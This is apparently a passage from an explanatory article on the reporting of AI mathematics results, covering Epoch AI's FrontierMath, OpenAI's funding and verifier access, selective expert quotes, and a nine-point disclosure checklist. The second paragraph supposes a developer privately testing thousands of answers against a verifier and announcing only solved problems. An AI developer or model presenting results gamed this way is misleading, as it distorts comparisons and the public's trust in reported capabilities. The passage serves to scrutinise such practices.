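Tao attributes part of the problem to money, because the AI industry rewards "demonstrable, quotable, benchmarkable achievement". Evaluators can also have financial ties to developers. OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath and is the only organisation to have bought access to the programs that check answers to Epoch AI's open problems. Epoch AI developed and owns this problem set independently. It offers access to the programs to anyone and uses the proceeds to expand the set.

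A developer with a verifier could test thousands of candidate answers in private, train a model on the verifier's results and announce only the problems it solved. The solutions would be genuine, but the success rate would not be comparable with a rival's rate from four runs under Epoch AI's conditions. OpenAI's purchase of access is not evidence that it has done this, but it is a good reason to compare models only on runs that Epoch AI carries out itself and to ask developers how they have used the verifiers.

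Expert praise in an announcement needs careful reading, because the developer chooses which comments to print. The experts may still be frank. In OpenAI's May post, for example, Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had improved our understanding of discrete geometry.

### A reporting checklist

A developer could answer most of these doubts by publishing the following with each result:

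1. The exact statement, the best earlier result, and where the developer looked for others.
2. Every problem the model tried, and how the developer chose them.
3. The number of attempts at each problem, including failures, and the rule for stopping.
4. The prompts, and everything people contributed between the first prompt and the final text.
5. The total cost, including failed attempts.
6. The model's name and version, and whether outsiders can run it.
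7. Who or what checked each result, and which results depend on others that nobody has checked.
8. Any payments or other ties between the developer and the people who set, checked or praised the work.
9. A dated log of corrections and withdrawals.
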